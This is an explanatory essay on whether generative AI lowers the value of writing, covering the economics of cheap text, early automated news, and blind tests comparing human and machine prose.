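# Generative AI and the Value of Writing and Creative Work

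## What "the value of writing" can mean

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or computer code on request. The programs that produce text, called language models, came into wide use after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Anyone with an internet connection can now get a page of readable prose within seconds, for little or no money. Writers, publishers and economists disagree about whether this makes writing worth less. Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how much readers like machine-written text (text whose sentences mostly came from a program, whether or not a person edited them afterwards). But much of it arises because people use the word "value" to mean at least five different things.

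### Five kinds of value

The plainest meaning is money, either what a buyer pays for a piece of writing or what a writer earns in a year. The Editorial Freelancers Association's *2026 Rate Chart*, based on a survey of more than 1,100 of its members, puts blog posts for hire at 25 to 45 cents a word. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Writers and Authors* gives a median annual wage of $73,690 for the whole occupation in the United States in May 2023.

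The value of writing can also mean its quality as readers judge it. A reader given two short stories with the authors' names removed can say which is better without considering money or the author.

Some readers also care that a person wrote the work. Someone moved by a memoir of a long illness may feel cheated on learning that the illness never happened, even though the text is the same. A work's provenance is who or what made it and how, and for some kinds of writing, provenance is part of what readers want.

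Writing can also be valuable for what it shows about its writer. An employer reads a cover letter partly for evidence that the applicant can think clearly and made an effort. Economists call the letter a signal, an observable act from which others infer a hidden quality.

The last kind of value is variety, which belongs to a body of writing rather than to any single text. A teacher who marks thirty essays that all use the same examples in the same order might give each one a good grade and still feel that the class has produced less than last year's did, because the essays are less varied. A whole culture's writing can also be more or less varied.

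These kinds of value can easily move in opposite directions. For example, an online shop that has a program describe its kettles pays less for the words, but customers may well get a clearer description, and hardly anyone cares who wrote it.

A love letter never had a market price to lose. Suppose a suitor has a program write one, and it comes out more graceful than anything the suitor could have managed. The quality has gone up and the letter has lost most of its point, since the recipient was reading it for evidence of one particular person's attention. (The problem is older than computers: in Edmond Rostand's play of 1897, Cyrano de Bergerac writes another man's love letters, and it ends badly.)

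A novel can have value in all five senses. A novelist might write as well as ever but earn less because more titles compete for readers' time. Readers might enjoy each machine-written thriller even as thrillers as a whole grow more alike. A few authors whom readers follow by name might be able to charge more. The claim that AI makes novels worth less would then be true in two or three senses and false in the others.

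### Why one more page costs almost nothing

A language model writes by predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large amount of text. The model predicts the next word in a passage, and the training process adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct word slightly more probable. Vassar College's *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025), a set of lecture slides, contrasts this with an older kind of program that counted how often short runs of words occurred. After training, the model can take any text and assign a probability to every possible next word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the word after "So long and thanks for" has a 44 percent probability of being "all" and a 33 percent probability of being "the". The model picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the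 process. Commercial models are also trained further to follow instructions.

Training is expensive, but a developer pays for it once per model. Generating another page takes only a few hundred rounds of prediction. Companies charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens make about 75 English words, so a standard manuscript page of 250 words is about 333 tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's top current model, or 1.3 cents a page. On its cheapest current model, Haiku 5.5, the page costs about a sixtieth of a cent. A freelancer charging the association's blog-post rates gets $62.50 to $112.50 for the same page, roughly 4,700 to 8,400 times the price on Fable.

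Actual bills are higher because many models first produce hidden reasoning, which companies bill as output. If that reasoning were ten times as long as the page, the total cost would be about 15 cents. But prices are falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance on standard tests falls by a factor of 3 to 1,000 each year. Some of those tests are in mathematics, so the estimates are a poor guide to how fast good prose gets cheaper, but the rate hardly matters when a page already costs only 1.3 cents.

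The comparison leaves out the time of the person using the AI, who has to decide what the page is for, read the output and correct it. The freelancers charge $74.50 to $87.50 an hour for blog posts, so fifteen minutes of such a person's time costs about $20, some 1,500 times as much as generating the text. A page that someone has checked and takes responsibility for therefore still costs real money, even though the text itself is nearly free.

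Printing and then the internet made copies cheap, but a new text still took its writer days or months. Language models lower the cost of producing the first copy. Every's *When Content Creation Goes to Zero* (2023) predicted that AI would push this cost to zero for digital goods.

### Water and diamonds

Something that costs nothing can still be worth something. Adam Smith explained why in *Of the Origin and Use of Money*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), where he separated "value in use", meaning how useful a thing is, from "value in exchange", meaning what other goods it will buy. "Nothing is more useful than water: but it will purchase scarce any thing." His opposite example was a diamond, which has little use but can buy many other goods.

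A century later the economists Carl Menger, William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras explained the puzzle by looking at the value of the last unit instead of the total value. The first litre of water in a day keeps a person alive, and the hundredth washes a car. Since one litre is as good as another, nobody pays more for any of them than the least important use is worth. Diamonds are so scarce that even the last one goes to a buyer who badly wants it. A price therefore measures what one more unit is worth to somebody, so it can be very low even for something people need to live.

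If text becomes very plentiful, the price of an ordinary page should fall towards the cost of producing it, while people get more use out of writing than before. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay, can grow while writers' incomes shrink. For example, an exporter who used to send letters in broken English and now sends clear ones has benefited considerably without paying a writer. A fall in freelance rates would therefore be good evidence that writing for hire had become less scarce, but weak evidence about how useful writing is.

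### The argument that value must fall

Economists call a new tool a substitute for a worker if it replaces the work, and a complement if it makes the work more productive or more wanted. The case for pessimism rests on substitution. A programmer's blog, I Like Kill Nerds' *The Last Generation of Professional Writers Is Already Alive* (2026), makes it about as bluntly as anyone: AI writes well enough, at a cost of nearly zero, and so the profession is finished. Predictions of this sort are older than ChatGPT. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

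1. Machine-written text is nearly free.
2. Readers find it as good as human prose.
3. Buyers accept it in place of human work, knowingly or not.
4. Demand for text does not grow enough to absorb the extra supply.

If all four premises are true, what people pay for human writing has to fall. A buyer who can get an equivalent page for a cent won't pay $60, and writers will compete for the remaining commissions. This reasoning seems sound, so the dispute has to be about the premises, and most of them are more complicated than they look.

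I Like Kill Nerds holds a weaker version of the premise about quality, that AI writing is good enough. The post denies that AI writes better than people and allows that in some kinds of writing it may never do so. The weaker premise is sufficient for the argument where buyers only want something adequate, as with the kettles, but it gives much less support where readers are looking for the best novel of the year.

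"Knowingly or not" covers two quite different situations. Buyers who knowingly accept machine-written text must not care much about provenance. Buyers who accept it unknowingly may care a great deal, and simply be unable to tell. The second situation has a long history: the Editorial Freelancers Association lists 50 cents to a dollar a word for ghostwriting a memoir, and the readers of such a book get a life story that the person on the cover did not write. (That person did at least live the life.)

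If the average price of a page drops from $60 to $6, total spending on writing falls unless buyers order at least ten times as many pages. Even then, human writers share in that spending only if enough of the orders go to them. Readers also don't gain more hours to read. When the number of works grows faster than demand, sales or attention per work fall, which is known as market dilution. Even bad books can cause it by crowding search results.

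Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is only about money. Weaker assumptions are enough to show that a text can reveal less about its writer. Once any applicant can get a polished cover letter for a cent, polish no longer distinguishes careful applicants from the rest, whatever readers think of machine prose. Variety depends on how similar the new texts are to one another, which none of the four premises addresses. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) argues that variety falls most when people present or edit text written by a program, and still falls, though probably less, when they write for themselves and take suggestions from the program.

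The premises also conflict somewhat over time. Models learn from human writing, and *Market Design for AI* (2026) points out that if AI firms take this writing without paying, and their products then largely replace it, people have much less reason to invest in high-quality work. Widespread substitution could use up the supply of good new writing that later models would train on.

### The opposing argument

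*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) lists four effects that standard price theory predicts when an input becomes cheap: people use more of it, new uses appear, substitutes may lose value, and complements may gain value. Pessimists mostly focus on the loss to substitutes. Their opponents start from the other effects and add a claim about what people want as they get richer.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, model which skills complement tools for thinking. In their model, these tools replace skill in carrying out a task. They always increase the value of noticing that something is worth starting or improving, but may or may not increase the value of knowing which action to take in a given situation. For a reporter, this would mean that easier drafting makes an eye for an untold story more valuable, but might not do the same for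 a sure sense of how to tell it. Fourie, in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, sees a similar gain, since easier drafting lets an author test more versions of an argument. But Fourie also argues that writing forms the judgment an author brings to later work, so an author who hands over the first attempt to put a problem into words can end up with a better text and worse judgment. A tool that complements a skill today could therefore also weaken it over time.

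The argument from new demand also goes back to Jevons. As Arachne's *The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence* recounts, other economists in the 1860s hoped that more efficient engines would make England's coal last longer. Jevons answered that cheaper power would lead people to burn more of it. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, applies this to office work in a post quoted by Willison (2025). He expects most future use of AI to go to things nobody does today, such as reviewing contracts that would have gone unread. Examples in writing might include a village history for forty readers, or a manual in a language with too few speakers to have had one. Such texts would not displace writers, but they need not employ any either. Jevons's argument concerned the amount of coal used and leaves open what miners would earn. The Common Reader's *The Economic Paradox That (We Hope!) Might Save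 Us All* raises the same doubt about white-collar work generally. Employers may hire more people once salaries have dropped, but few AI executives will guess how far salaries would have to drop.

Readers could gain from the extra supply even if writers do not. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) argue in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* that because nobody can reliably predict which books will succeed, more attempts should produce more good ones. Suppose releases double from 1,000 to 2,000 and the spread of quality stays the same. A book as good as the old 100th-best would now rank 200th, so the new 100th-best would be better. If average quality also falls, the 100th-best book could be better or worse than before, depending on which change is larger. New releases on Amazon have nearly tripled since 2022.

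Writers might also sell their work to AI firms as training data. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) describes a model in which AI firms pay for the works they train on, and displaced creators can then earn more as AI improves, even though it takes more of their sales.

The boldest claim in the case is that people will pay extra for human work. Imas's *What will be scarce?* begins with farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today. Food became cheap, and because people could only eat so much, they spent the savings on other things. If AI makes standardized goods cheap in the same way, Imas expects spending to move towards what the essay calls the relational sector. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas described this as goods and services for which human involvement is part of the value. Part of the appeal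 is exclusivity, since people want some things more when others cannot have them, and more income does not easily satisfy that desire. Imas adds that labour's share of total income may still shrink, and that the argument fits rich countries better than poor ones.

Whether it helps writers depends on questions the general argument leaves open. A novel or a memoir plausibly belongs to the relational sector, but a product description for a kettle does not, and much paid writing is closer to the product description. People who want human involvement may also spend their money on restaurants and piano lessons instead of books. And readers will pay extra for a human author only if they have some assurance that a human wrote the text, which the text alone may not give them.

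## First reactions to machine-written prose, 2014 to 2023

News agencies were publishing machine-written text years before ChatGPT. Their programs were much simpler than language models and could only turn tables of numbers into short reports. But researchers could use those reports for an early check of two premises of the pessimists' argument: that readers find machine prose as good as human prose, and that demand will not grow enough to absorb the extra supply.

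### Stories made from tables

Automated news writing comes from weather forecasting. Graefe's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016) describes a program, then almost 50 years old, that ranked the outputs of a weather model by importance and described them with about eighty ready-made phrases. Financial news services later did much the same with company figures, because their clients wanted the numbers fast. In July 2014 the Associated Press (AP), one of the world's largest news agencies, began automating its stories on companies' quarterly earnings.

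AP's January 2015 story on Apple is typical. It gives Apple's profit as $3.06 per share, adds that the results "surpassed Wall Street expectations", and gives the analysts' average estimate, $2.60. A program can produce this by filling slots in a template with a company's name and numbers from a database. To choose the verb, it only has to check which of the two figures is larger.

Sports reports needed more judgment, which people supplied in advance. *What percentage of news would be written by computers in 15 years?* (Blackman, 2012) quotes at length from Steven Levy's Wired feature about Narrative Science, a company that grew out of a program for writing up baseball games. The company hired journalists to build templates and list possible angles, such as a comeback or one player's great day. The program then picked an angle that fitted the data. Baseball fans had already built models of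 each team's chance of winning at any point in a game. If one turn at bat moved that chance from 40 to 60 percent, the program could make that turn the dramatic moment of the story.

The angle of the stories could also be adjusted to suit readers. Officials of the Big Ten, an American college sports conference, found the stories about their teams' defeats humiliating, so the engineers changed the settings to praise the losing players. Reports on children's games left out dropped catches because parents did not want to read about them.

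Automation removed most ordinary errors but introduced some strange ones. An AP manager told Graefe that the error rate in earnings stories fell from about 7 percent to about 1 percent. However, in July 2015 an automated story reported that Netflix shares had lost 71 percent of their value since the start of the year, a figure a business reporter would probably have questioned. The program had not accounted for a stock split. Each old share had become seven, each worth 29 percent of the old price, so investors had about doubled their money.

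AP's reporters used to write about 300 earnings stories a quarter, and with the software the agency published more than 3,000. AP said that nobody lost a job and that the time saved went into other reporting. Nieman Lab's *The AP's automated coverage of the stock market increases trading* (2016) reports a study by three university researchers. About 57 percent of the companies that AP covered with the software had received no AP coverage before, and trading in the newly covered companies' shares rose by about 38 percent. AP collaborated on the study, and its account of its own staffing is hardly neutral. Still, the numbers fit the optimists' picture of new demand quite well, since most of these stories had no human writer to displace and investors apparently found them useful.

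### The byline experiments

The earliest tests of readers' reactions were small or incomplete. In 2014 Christer Clerwall gave 46 Swedish students a football report without a byline, written by either a journalist or a program, and they could not tell which had written it. Another team gave 232 Dutch speakers only machine-written articles and varied the byline. Clerwall tested only the effect of the text and the other team tested only the effect of the byline, so neither study could show which mattered more.

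For *Readers' perception of computer-generated news* (2016), Graefe, Haim and colleagues had 986 German readers rate two articles each in December 2014, one on a second-division soccer match and one on a carmaker's share price. A journalist had written some of the articles, and a program had written the others. Each byline named either a journalist or a computer, sometimes falsely.

Readers rated an article higher when the byline named a journalist, whether a person or a machine had written it. This is an early case of what is now called the disclosure penalty, the drop in a text's ratings when readers learn that a machine wrote it or helped. In most individual comparisons the difference was too small to be statistically reliable, but readers found machine-written articles clearly more readable under a journalist's name. Researchers later repeated the test with stories by ChatGPT.

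The text itself affected readers' ratings more than the label did. Readers rated the machine-written articles higher for credibility and journalistic expertise, but found the human-written ones more readable. When the bylines were accurate, the human articles scored 2.9 for readability on a five-point scale and the machine articles 2.2, both below the midpoint. The study defined "readable" as entertaining, interesting, vivid and well written, a high standard for a report on a carmaker's shares. Haim suggested that readers trusted the machine's articles because they contained many figures, given to two decimal places.

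The experiment also tested the Dutch team's suggestion that machine text got good ratings because readers expected little from a computer and were pleasantly surprised by competent writing. If that were so, a journalist's article should have received higher ratings when it was falsely credited to a computer, but it received lower ones.

Two of the researchers then asked readers directly about their expectations in experiments published in 2017. Readers expected human-written news to be more readable and of higher quality, though no more credible, and articles of both kinds rarely met their expectations for quality. Readers who saw a single article rated human and machine text about the same. Those who saw one of each preferred the human article for readability and the machine article for credibility. Most people read the news one article at a time, so the single-article result may better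 predict whether a publisher could use machine-written articles without readers rating them lower.

The 2014 experiment used only four texts, one by each kind of author on each topic. A result about "machine-written news" could therefore be a result about two particular articles. Pooling many experiments should help with this, and Graefe and Bohlken (2020), in *Automated Journalism*, did so for 12 studies with 4,473 participants. They expressed each result as Cohen's *d*:

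*d* = (average rating of human-written news − average rating of automated news) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. A *d* of 1 means that human-written news scored one standard deviation higher, and a negative *d* means that automated news scored higher. The authors describe the overall results as no difference in credibility (0.0), a small human advantage in quality (0.5) and a huge one in readability (2.8).

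The overall difference in credibility was zero, but two kinds of study produced opposite results. When researchers showed people the same text under different bylines, the journalist's byline raised credibility by 0.5. When they showed different texts with truthful bylines, automated news scored 0.5 higher. When they showed different texts without bylines, credibility was equal. The studies with different texts and truthful bylines cannot separate the effect of the text from that of the label, and the automated articles in them may have been better.

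The pooled readability effect of 2.8 standard deviations is hard to believe. The 986-reader experiment was the largest of the twelve, and its readability gap with true bylines was 0.7 points. For 0.7 points to equal 2.8 standard deviations, the standard deviation would have to be a quarter of a point, which would mean nearly everyone gave almost the same rating. The effect size that Graefe and colleagues reported for the text itself converts to a *d* of about 0.56. Human writers probably had an advantage in readability, since it appeared in every type of comparison, but it was likely much smaller than the pooled number. Graefe and Bohlken decline to draw practical conclusions from the comparisons of unlabelled texts, because the human articles chosen for them may have been unusually good. The later study *Audience reception of news articles made with various levels of automation*, with 4,734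 British readers, describes the findings of this literature as inconsistent.

Readers seem to have trusted machine-written routine news about as much as a journalist's, but enjoyed it less. This supports the premise about quality for buyers who only want earnings reported. It is little help in predicting what would happen to columns or novels, which no template could produce.

### GPT-3 and the Guardian's robot

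The pooled analysis appeared in July 2020, the same month OpenAI began giving a few hundred software developers access to the language model GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2. GPT-3 would continue a resignation letter or a poem from its opening, without needing a table of data or a template.

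Farhad Manjoo, a New York Times columnist, wrote about GPT-3 that month in a column that Gulf News reprinted as *Artificial intelligence*. Manjoo had never worried about losing work to a computer because it had never seemed possible. Now GPT-3 was turning bullet points into polite emails and had made up an interview in which Barack Obama explains his lifetime ban from a buffet restaurant. The column ends with Manjoo imagining being "put out to pasture by a machine". The Dangerous Economist's *Will computer programs replace newspaper columnists?* (2020) connected the column to a macroeconomics class on structural unemployment, which arises when workers' skills no longer match the available jobs.

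Manjoo also noted that GPT-3 could make up facts. A template program for earnings reports could give a wrong profit figure if its data or rules were wrong, but it had no way to invent one. When the blogger Janelle Shane gave GPT-3 three sentences about whales, she could tell that its continuation was original because it was "pretty much dead wrong". The older programs had done well on credibility and badly on readability, and GPT-3 looked likely to do the reverse.

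On 8 September 2020 the Guardian published an essay headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" Tobitt (2020), in *Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece*, describes how it was made. Amana Fontanella-Khan, the Guardian's US opinion editor, and Liam Porr, a computer science student, gave GPT-3 an introduction to continue and asked for about 500 words on why humans have nothing to fear from AI. Porr generated eight essays, and Fontanella-Khan combined the parts she found most thought-provoking into one. Readers shared the published essay more than 46,000 times.

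An editor's note under the essay explained the splicing, but the Guardian did not publish the eight originals or show its edits. The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) objected that nobody could tell how much of the result was GPT-3's work, and said the editors had probably thrown out a lot of incomprehensible text. The science writer Martin Robbins compared the method to pasting together lines from spam emails and crediting the spammers with *Hamlet*.

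Fontanella-Khan replied that the Guardian had treated GPT-3 like any other contributor, keeping its best and most interesting arguments. She said the paper could have run any of the essays whole, but readers would have missed the range of styles. The Guardian added that the piece took less time to edit than many human op-eds.

Her comparison with ordinary editing leaves out how much choosing from eight drafts can improve an essay. Suppose a program writes a good paragraph one time in four, and an essay has five paragraphs. If each paragraph is an independent try, all five will be good in about one essay in a thousand. An editor with eight versions of each paragraph has a 90 percent chance of finding a good version of any one paragraph, and about a 59 percent chance of finding good versions of all five. The one-in-four rate is invented, and real paragraphs also have to fit together. But the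 example shows how a finished essay could look fine even if the typical output was poor, which is why critics wanted to see the drafts.

The critics were asking what GPT-3 could do alone. For the price of writing, it matters just as much what a publisher can get from a program plus an editor, and on that question the essay was reasonable evidence. A competent editor had produced a popular opinion piece without commissioning a writer. (How much of the popularity came from the headline is anyone's guess.)

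### Who would lose work first

Some forecasters expected machines to hurt the dullest writing first. In September 2020 the blogger Russell Davies cited a remark on Twitter that machine text would be recognizable by its smooth, shallow surface, with few obvious errors. Davies noted that most corporate writing already aims for this style, so GPT-3 would threaten corporate copywriters before novelists and poets. He also hoped that quirky writing would come to earn a premium. A colleague of his often writes "dang", which is unusual in Britain, and he thought this might help readers recognize her as human. That may have been optimistic, since a program can learn such habits too.

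In 2022, after a week of playing with GPT-3, Read reached a similar view in *AI Is Going to Put Posters Out of Business*. He thought its usual prose was what "a smart and contemptuous 10th-grader" would hand in. It imitated Donald Trump well, because it had so many transcripts to learn from, and Jane Austen only passably. Read concluded that writers who depend on style or unexpected connections were fairly safe, while those paid to respond quickly and legibly to a prompt, such as people who write articles built around popular search terms, were at risk. He also thought GPT-3 could replace nearly everything on Twitter without much loss of quality. That forecast concerns unpaid writing, so it does not depend on the labour market.

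Stephen Marche expected the writer's job to change. In April 2021 he wrote a New Yorker essay, quoted at length on the blog The Teeming Brain, about Sudowrite, a writing tool built on GPT-3. Marche had it continue Coleridge's unfinished "Kubla Khan" and said he would have believed that Coleridge wrote the result. He imagined writers feeding in scraps of notes and choosing among the options it produced. Intention would be the art, and "the craft of language an afterthought". Gupta of Sudowrite told him that the writer becomes almost an editor, someone who decides what is good. Fontanella-Khan had already done similar work with her eight drafts.

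If Marche was right, easily produced text would make taste more valuable and fluency less so, a result similar to that of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's later model. But he leaves open how many people would be needed to choose among the text. One editor with a program might fill as many pages as several writers once did.

Fontanella-Khan expected little to change. She could imagine AI helping with stock market and sports reports, but she thought regular news articles would still need someone to interview people and opinion pages would still need human voices. Her argument depends on parts of the job other than composing sentences, so a model that writes better prose would not refute it, though it is less reassuring for writers whose work doesn't involve interviews.

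In July 2022, the writing coach behind the blog Inframethodology (2022) suggested that "writing a dissertation" might come to mean training an AI to write journal articles in one's name. The coach took some comfort in the fact that photography had not ended art classes. The comparison suggests that people who want to write will keep doing so, which could be true even if every paid writing job disappeared.

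### Predictions that can be checked

Some of the forecasts from these years are definite enough to be right or wrong.

- Kristian Hammond, co-founder of Narrative Science, September 2011: a computer program will win a Pulitzer Prize within five years, as Built In's *Narrative Science in the NYT* (2011) records. None did. Hammond repeated the forecast in 2012 and told a radio interviewer that if he was wrong, he was wrong about the timing.
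- Hammond again, April 2012: computers will write 90 percent of news stories in 15 years, according to J-Source, a Canadian journalism site. That puts the deadline in 2027, though Graefe and colleagues give it as 2025.
- Jim Kennedy of AP, 2016: the agency aims to automate 80 percent of its content by 2020. Kennedy told Nieman Lab that the goal was "more aspirational than real". In 2020 Graefe and Bohlken still found it difficult to name major publications that regularly automated their text.
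- Graefe and colleagues, 2016: readers will come to rate automated news more favourably, but stories built on fixed rules may later "get old" and send readers back to human styles.
- Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a survey of machine learning researchers: AI will outdo people at high-school essays by 2026 and at writing a bestselling book by 2049.
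- Davies, September 2020: corporate copywriters will feel the effects before novelists and poets do.
- Fontanella-Khan, September 2020: GPT-3 will not replace human journalists any time soon.
- Marche, April 2021: the undergraduate essay will soon be under severe pressure, and publishers will use AI to complete unfinished novels such as Austen's *Sanditon*.
- Read, 2022: programs will take over articles written to match popular searches, while stylish writers keep their work.
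- Every, 2023: the cost of creating digital goods will fall to zero. For plain text it nearly has.

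## What readers prefer when they do not know the author

Davies and Read both expected writers with a distinctive style to be safe from machines for longer than most. Researchers have since tested a version of that forecast by having language models imitate well-known authors in blind comparisons, where readers judge texts without knowing who or what wrote them. The results bear on the second premise of the pessimists' argument, that readers find machine prose as good as human prose. General readers mostly do, at least in short passages, but trained writers mostly don't unless the model was first trained on the books of the author it imitates.

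### Imitating fifty authors

The most thorough of these tests, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 28 writers, nearly all of them students or graduates of leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The models and the writers received the same assignments, which were to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors, among them Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Each assignment contained twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a summary of a real passage whose content the new excerpt had to cover. Five doctoral students in English helped choose the authors and prepare the assignments. The writers earned $75 per excerpt and could take as long as they liked.

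Judges then saw a human excerpt and a machine excerpt with the same content and said which was better written. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and said which imitation was closer to its style. The 28 writers served as expert judges but never judged their own work. The other judges were 516 college-educated readers in the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants.

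The study reports its results as odds ratios, which need some care. If readers choose the machine's excerpt with probability *p*, the odds of choosing it are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the odds of choosing the human one are (1 − *p*)/*p*. The study divides the first by the second:

odds ratio = (*p*/(1 − *p*))²

A ratio of 1 means a tie, and a ratio above 1 means more choices went to the machine. The squaring makes the ratios look more lopsided than the choices behind them. The table gives each ratio with the machine's share of the choices.

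| Judges and question | Models with instructions only | GPT-4o trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: better written? | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers: better written? | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Trained writers: closer in style? | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers: closer in style? | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

When the models had only instructions, the trained writers picked the human excerpt nearly three times as often as the machine's, though the study calls this a six- to eight-fold preference for human text. General readers already leaned slightly towards the machine on quality.

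The right-hand column shows the results after fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on chosen texts. The researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut the texts into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happens in each passage. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn these descriptions back into the author's own words, leaving out the passage used in the test. Each copy wrote one excerpt, and judges compared it with three human imitations of the same author.

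Now both groups preferred the AI's writing. The trained writers' preference on quality was modest. Given the margin of error, their true rate of choosing the AI's writing could be from about 52 to 63 percent, compared with 27 percent before. The two columns aren't perfectly comparable, since the first pools three models and 50 authors, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a change.

Fine-tuning apparently removed features that the trained writers disliked. Pangram, an AI detector (software that estimates how much of a text a machine wrote), flagged 97 percent of the excerpts from the instructed models but only 3 percent of those from the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the trained writers tended to reject excerpts with high Pangram scores, while general readers did not. Cliché density explained only about 16 percent of the link between detector score and rejection.

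One human writer imitating Marilynne Robinson opens by wondering about the difference between "craving something and fulfillment". The fine-tuned model's version opens with "Craving and its indulgence are really one and the same thing." Robinson's readers will probably recognise its confident, sermon-like tone. An expert judge also praised the rhythm of its later sentences about the dying wind and the sinking sun.

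The human writers who lost were talented but early in their careers, and they were writing in somebody else's voice. The researchers did not ask judges to compare the quality of the machine's excerpts with that of the originals by Robinson or Atwood, because judges might have recognised the originals or found them online. The fine-tuned models had also trained on nearly everything the author had published, while the human writers got twenty samples plus whatever they remembered from their own reading. The study is therefore good evidence that a machine can beat a skilled imitator over a page, which might worry a ghostwriter who continues a dead author's thriller series. It is much weaker evidence that a machine can write as well as the author it imitates.

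Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author, with a range of $25 to $276. At the human writers' rate, the same length would cost $25,000, so the median machine text is 99.7 percent cheaper. As Chakrabarty and colleagues say, this leaves out the human work of steering the model and turning its output into a publishable book. If an editor spent 100 hours on that at $80 an hour, the total would rise to about $8,100 and the saving would fall to 68 percent, which is still large. The 100 hours are a guess and could be far too few for a coherent novel. Publishers also seldom pay novelists by the word, so $25,000 isn't the going price of a novel.

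### Poems, demons and a newspaper quiz

Other tests are smaller or looser, but their results for general readers are mostly similar. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed non-experts short poems by famous poets and imitations by ChatGPT 3.5, using the first poems the program produced instead of picking the best. Read notes in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that participants correctly identified a poem's origin only 46.6 percent of the time. Random guessing would average 50 percent, and a score reliably below that means people could tell the two kinds of poem apart to some extent but had the labels the wrong way round. They also rated the machine's poems more highly. Porter and Machery argue that non-experts enjoyed the machine's poems more because they were simpler, and mistook the difficulty of the real ones for a program's incoherence.

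Readers preferred easier poems before computers existed. One of Read's subscribers cites the critic I. A. Richards, who in the 1920s gave Cambridge undergraduates poems without the poets' names. The students tended to prefer the mediocre poems and dismiss the difficult ones.

In August 2025, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog as a public test, all on the theme of "a demon". He wrote one, and the novelists Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron wrote one each. ChatGPT 5 wrote the other four, according to *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports the results from 964 voters. As a group, they judged the origin of three stories correctly and three wrongly, and were undecided on two. They rated a ChatGPT story highest, and the ChatGPT stories also had a higher average rating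 than the human ones. In a similar test two years earlier, Lawrence (2023) found that machine-written stories placed second and third.

Lawrence hated the result, and in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (Lawrence, 2025) he points out that the human contributors write long novels, so very short fiction is not their strength, while it is the form that suits AI best. He chose it anyway because he thinks a test should be set near the limit of what AI can do, where the outcome isn't obvious in advance. That makes sense for finding out where machines can now compete, but the result can't be carried over to novels. Lawrence also says that it was not a proper scientific study.

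The blog post *AIs can beat human fiction writers* raises a different problem. Its author considers only one of the eight stories competently written, and a human wrote it. If the human stories were below their writers' usual standard, then beating them is weaker evidence of AI's ability than the writers' reputations suggest.

The largest test by far was a quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson, which The New York Times published in March 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers took it and that 54 percent preferred the AI's writing. The passages were only about 50 to 75 words each. The blogger mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, quotes the newspaper's explanation that it had asked the AI "to choose an existing piece of strong writing" and then write its own version. The AI therefore chose the human passages it was compared with, and mleddy thought that not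 all of them were especially good.

The post *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.5 and gives the split for each pair. Readers chose the model's passage 50 percent of the time against Cormac McCarthy, 49 against Ursula Le Guin, 44 against Hilary Mantel, 48 against Elizabeth Bishop and 65 against Carl Sagan. These figures average 51 percent instead of 54, perhaps because they come from a different day. The model's lead comes entirely from the Sagan pair. Over the other four, readers chose the human passage about 52 percent of the time.

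The post's author preferred the human writer in every pair and tries to explain why. In the McCarthy passage, a character compares war to stone, and the comparison works in several ways because stone also lasts, was here before people, and is unaffected by what they think of it. Claude's answer to Le Guin says that a fever brought down "will rise again somewhere". This is meant to show that every cure has a drawback, but it doesn't. One commenter disagreed about Claude's answer to Mantel, which describes a man who writes letters with several meanings, and found at least three meanings in the answer.

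Two studies tested other languages. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, gave 20 volunteers at a public library in Mortara, in northern Italy, one story by Alberto Moravia and two that ChatGPT-4o had written to resemble it in plot and style. Farrell chose the Moravia story because it was short and dated from 1954, long before AI could have been used to write it. Moravia's story was 1,807 words long, and ChatGPT's were 1,626 and 1,331. ChatGPT's stories averaged 7.33 and 7.42 out of 10, and Moravia's averaged 6.83. Only 18 volunteers rated all three, and individual scores varied by about two points, so a gap of half a point could easily be chance. One reader said Moravia's story reminded them of an English novelist, apparently Nick Hornby, and some guessed that Cesare Pavese or Italo Calvino had written ChatGPT's stories.

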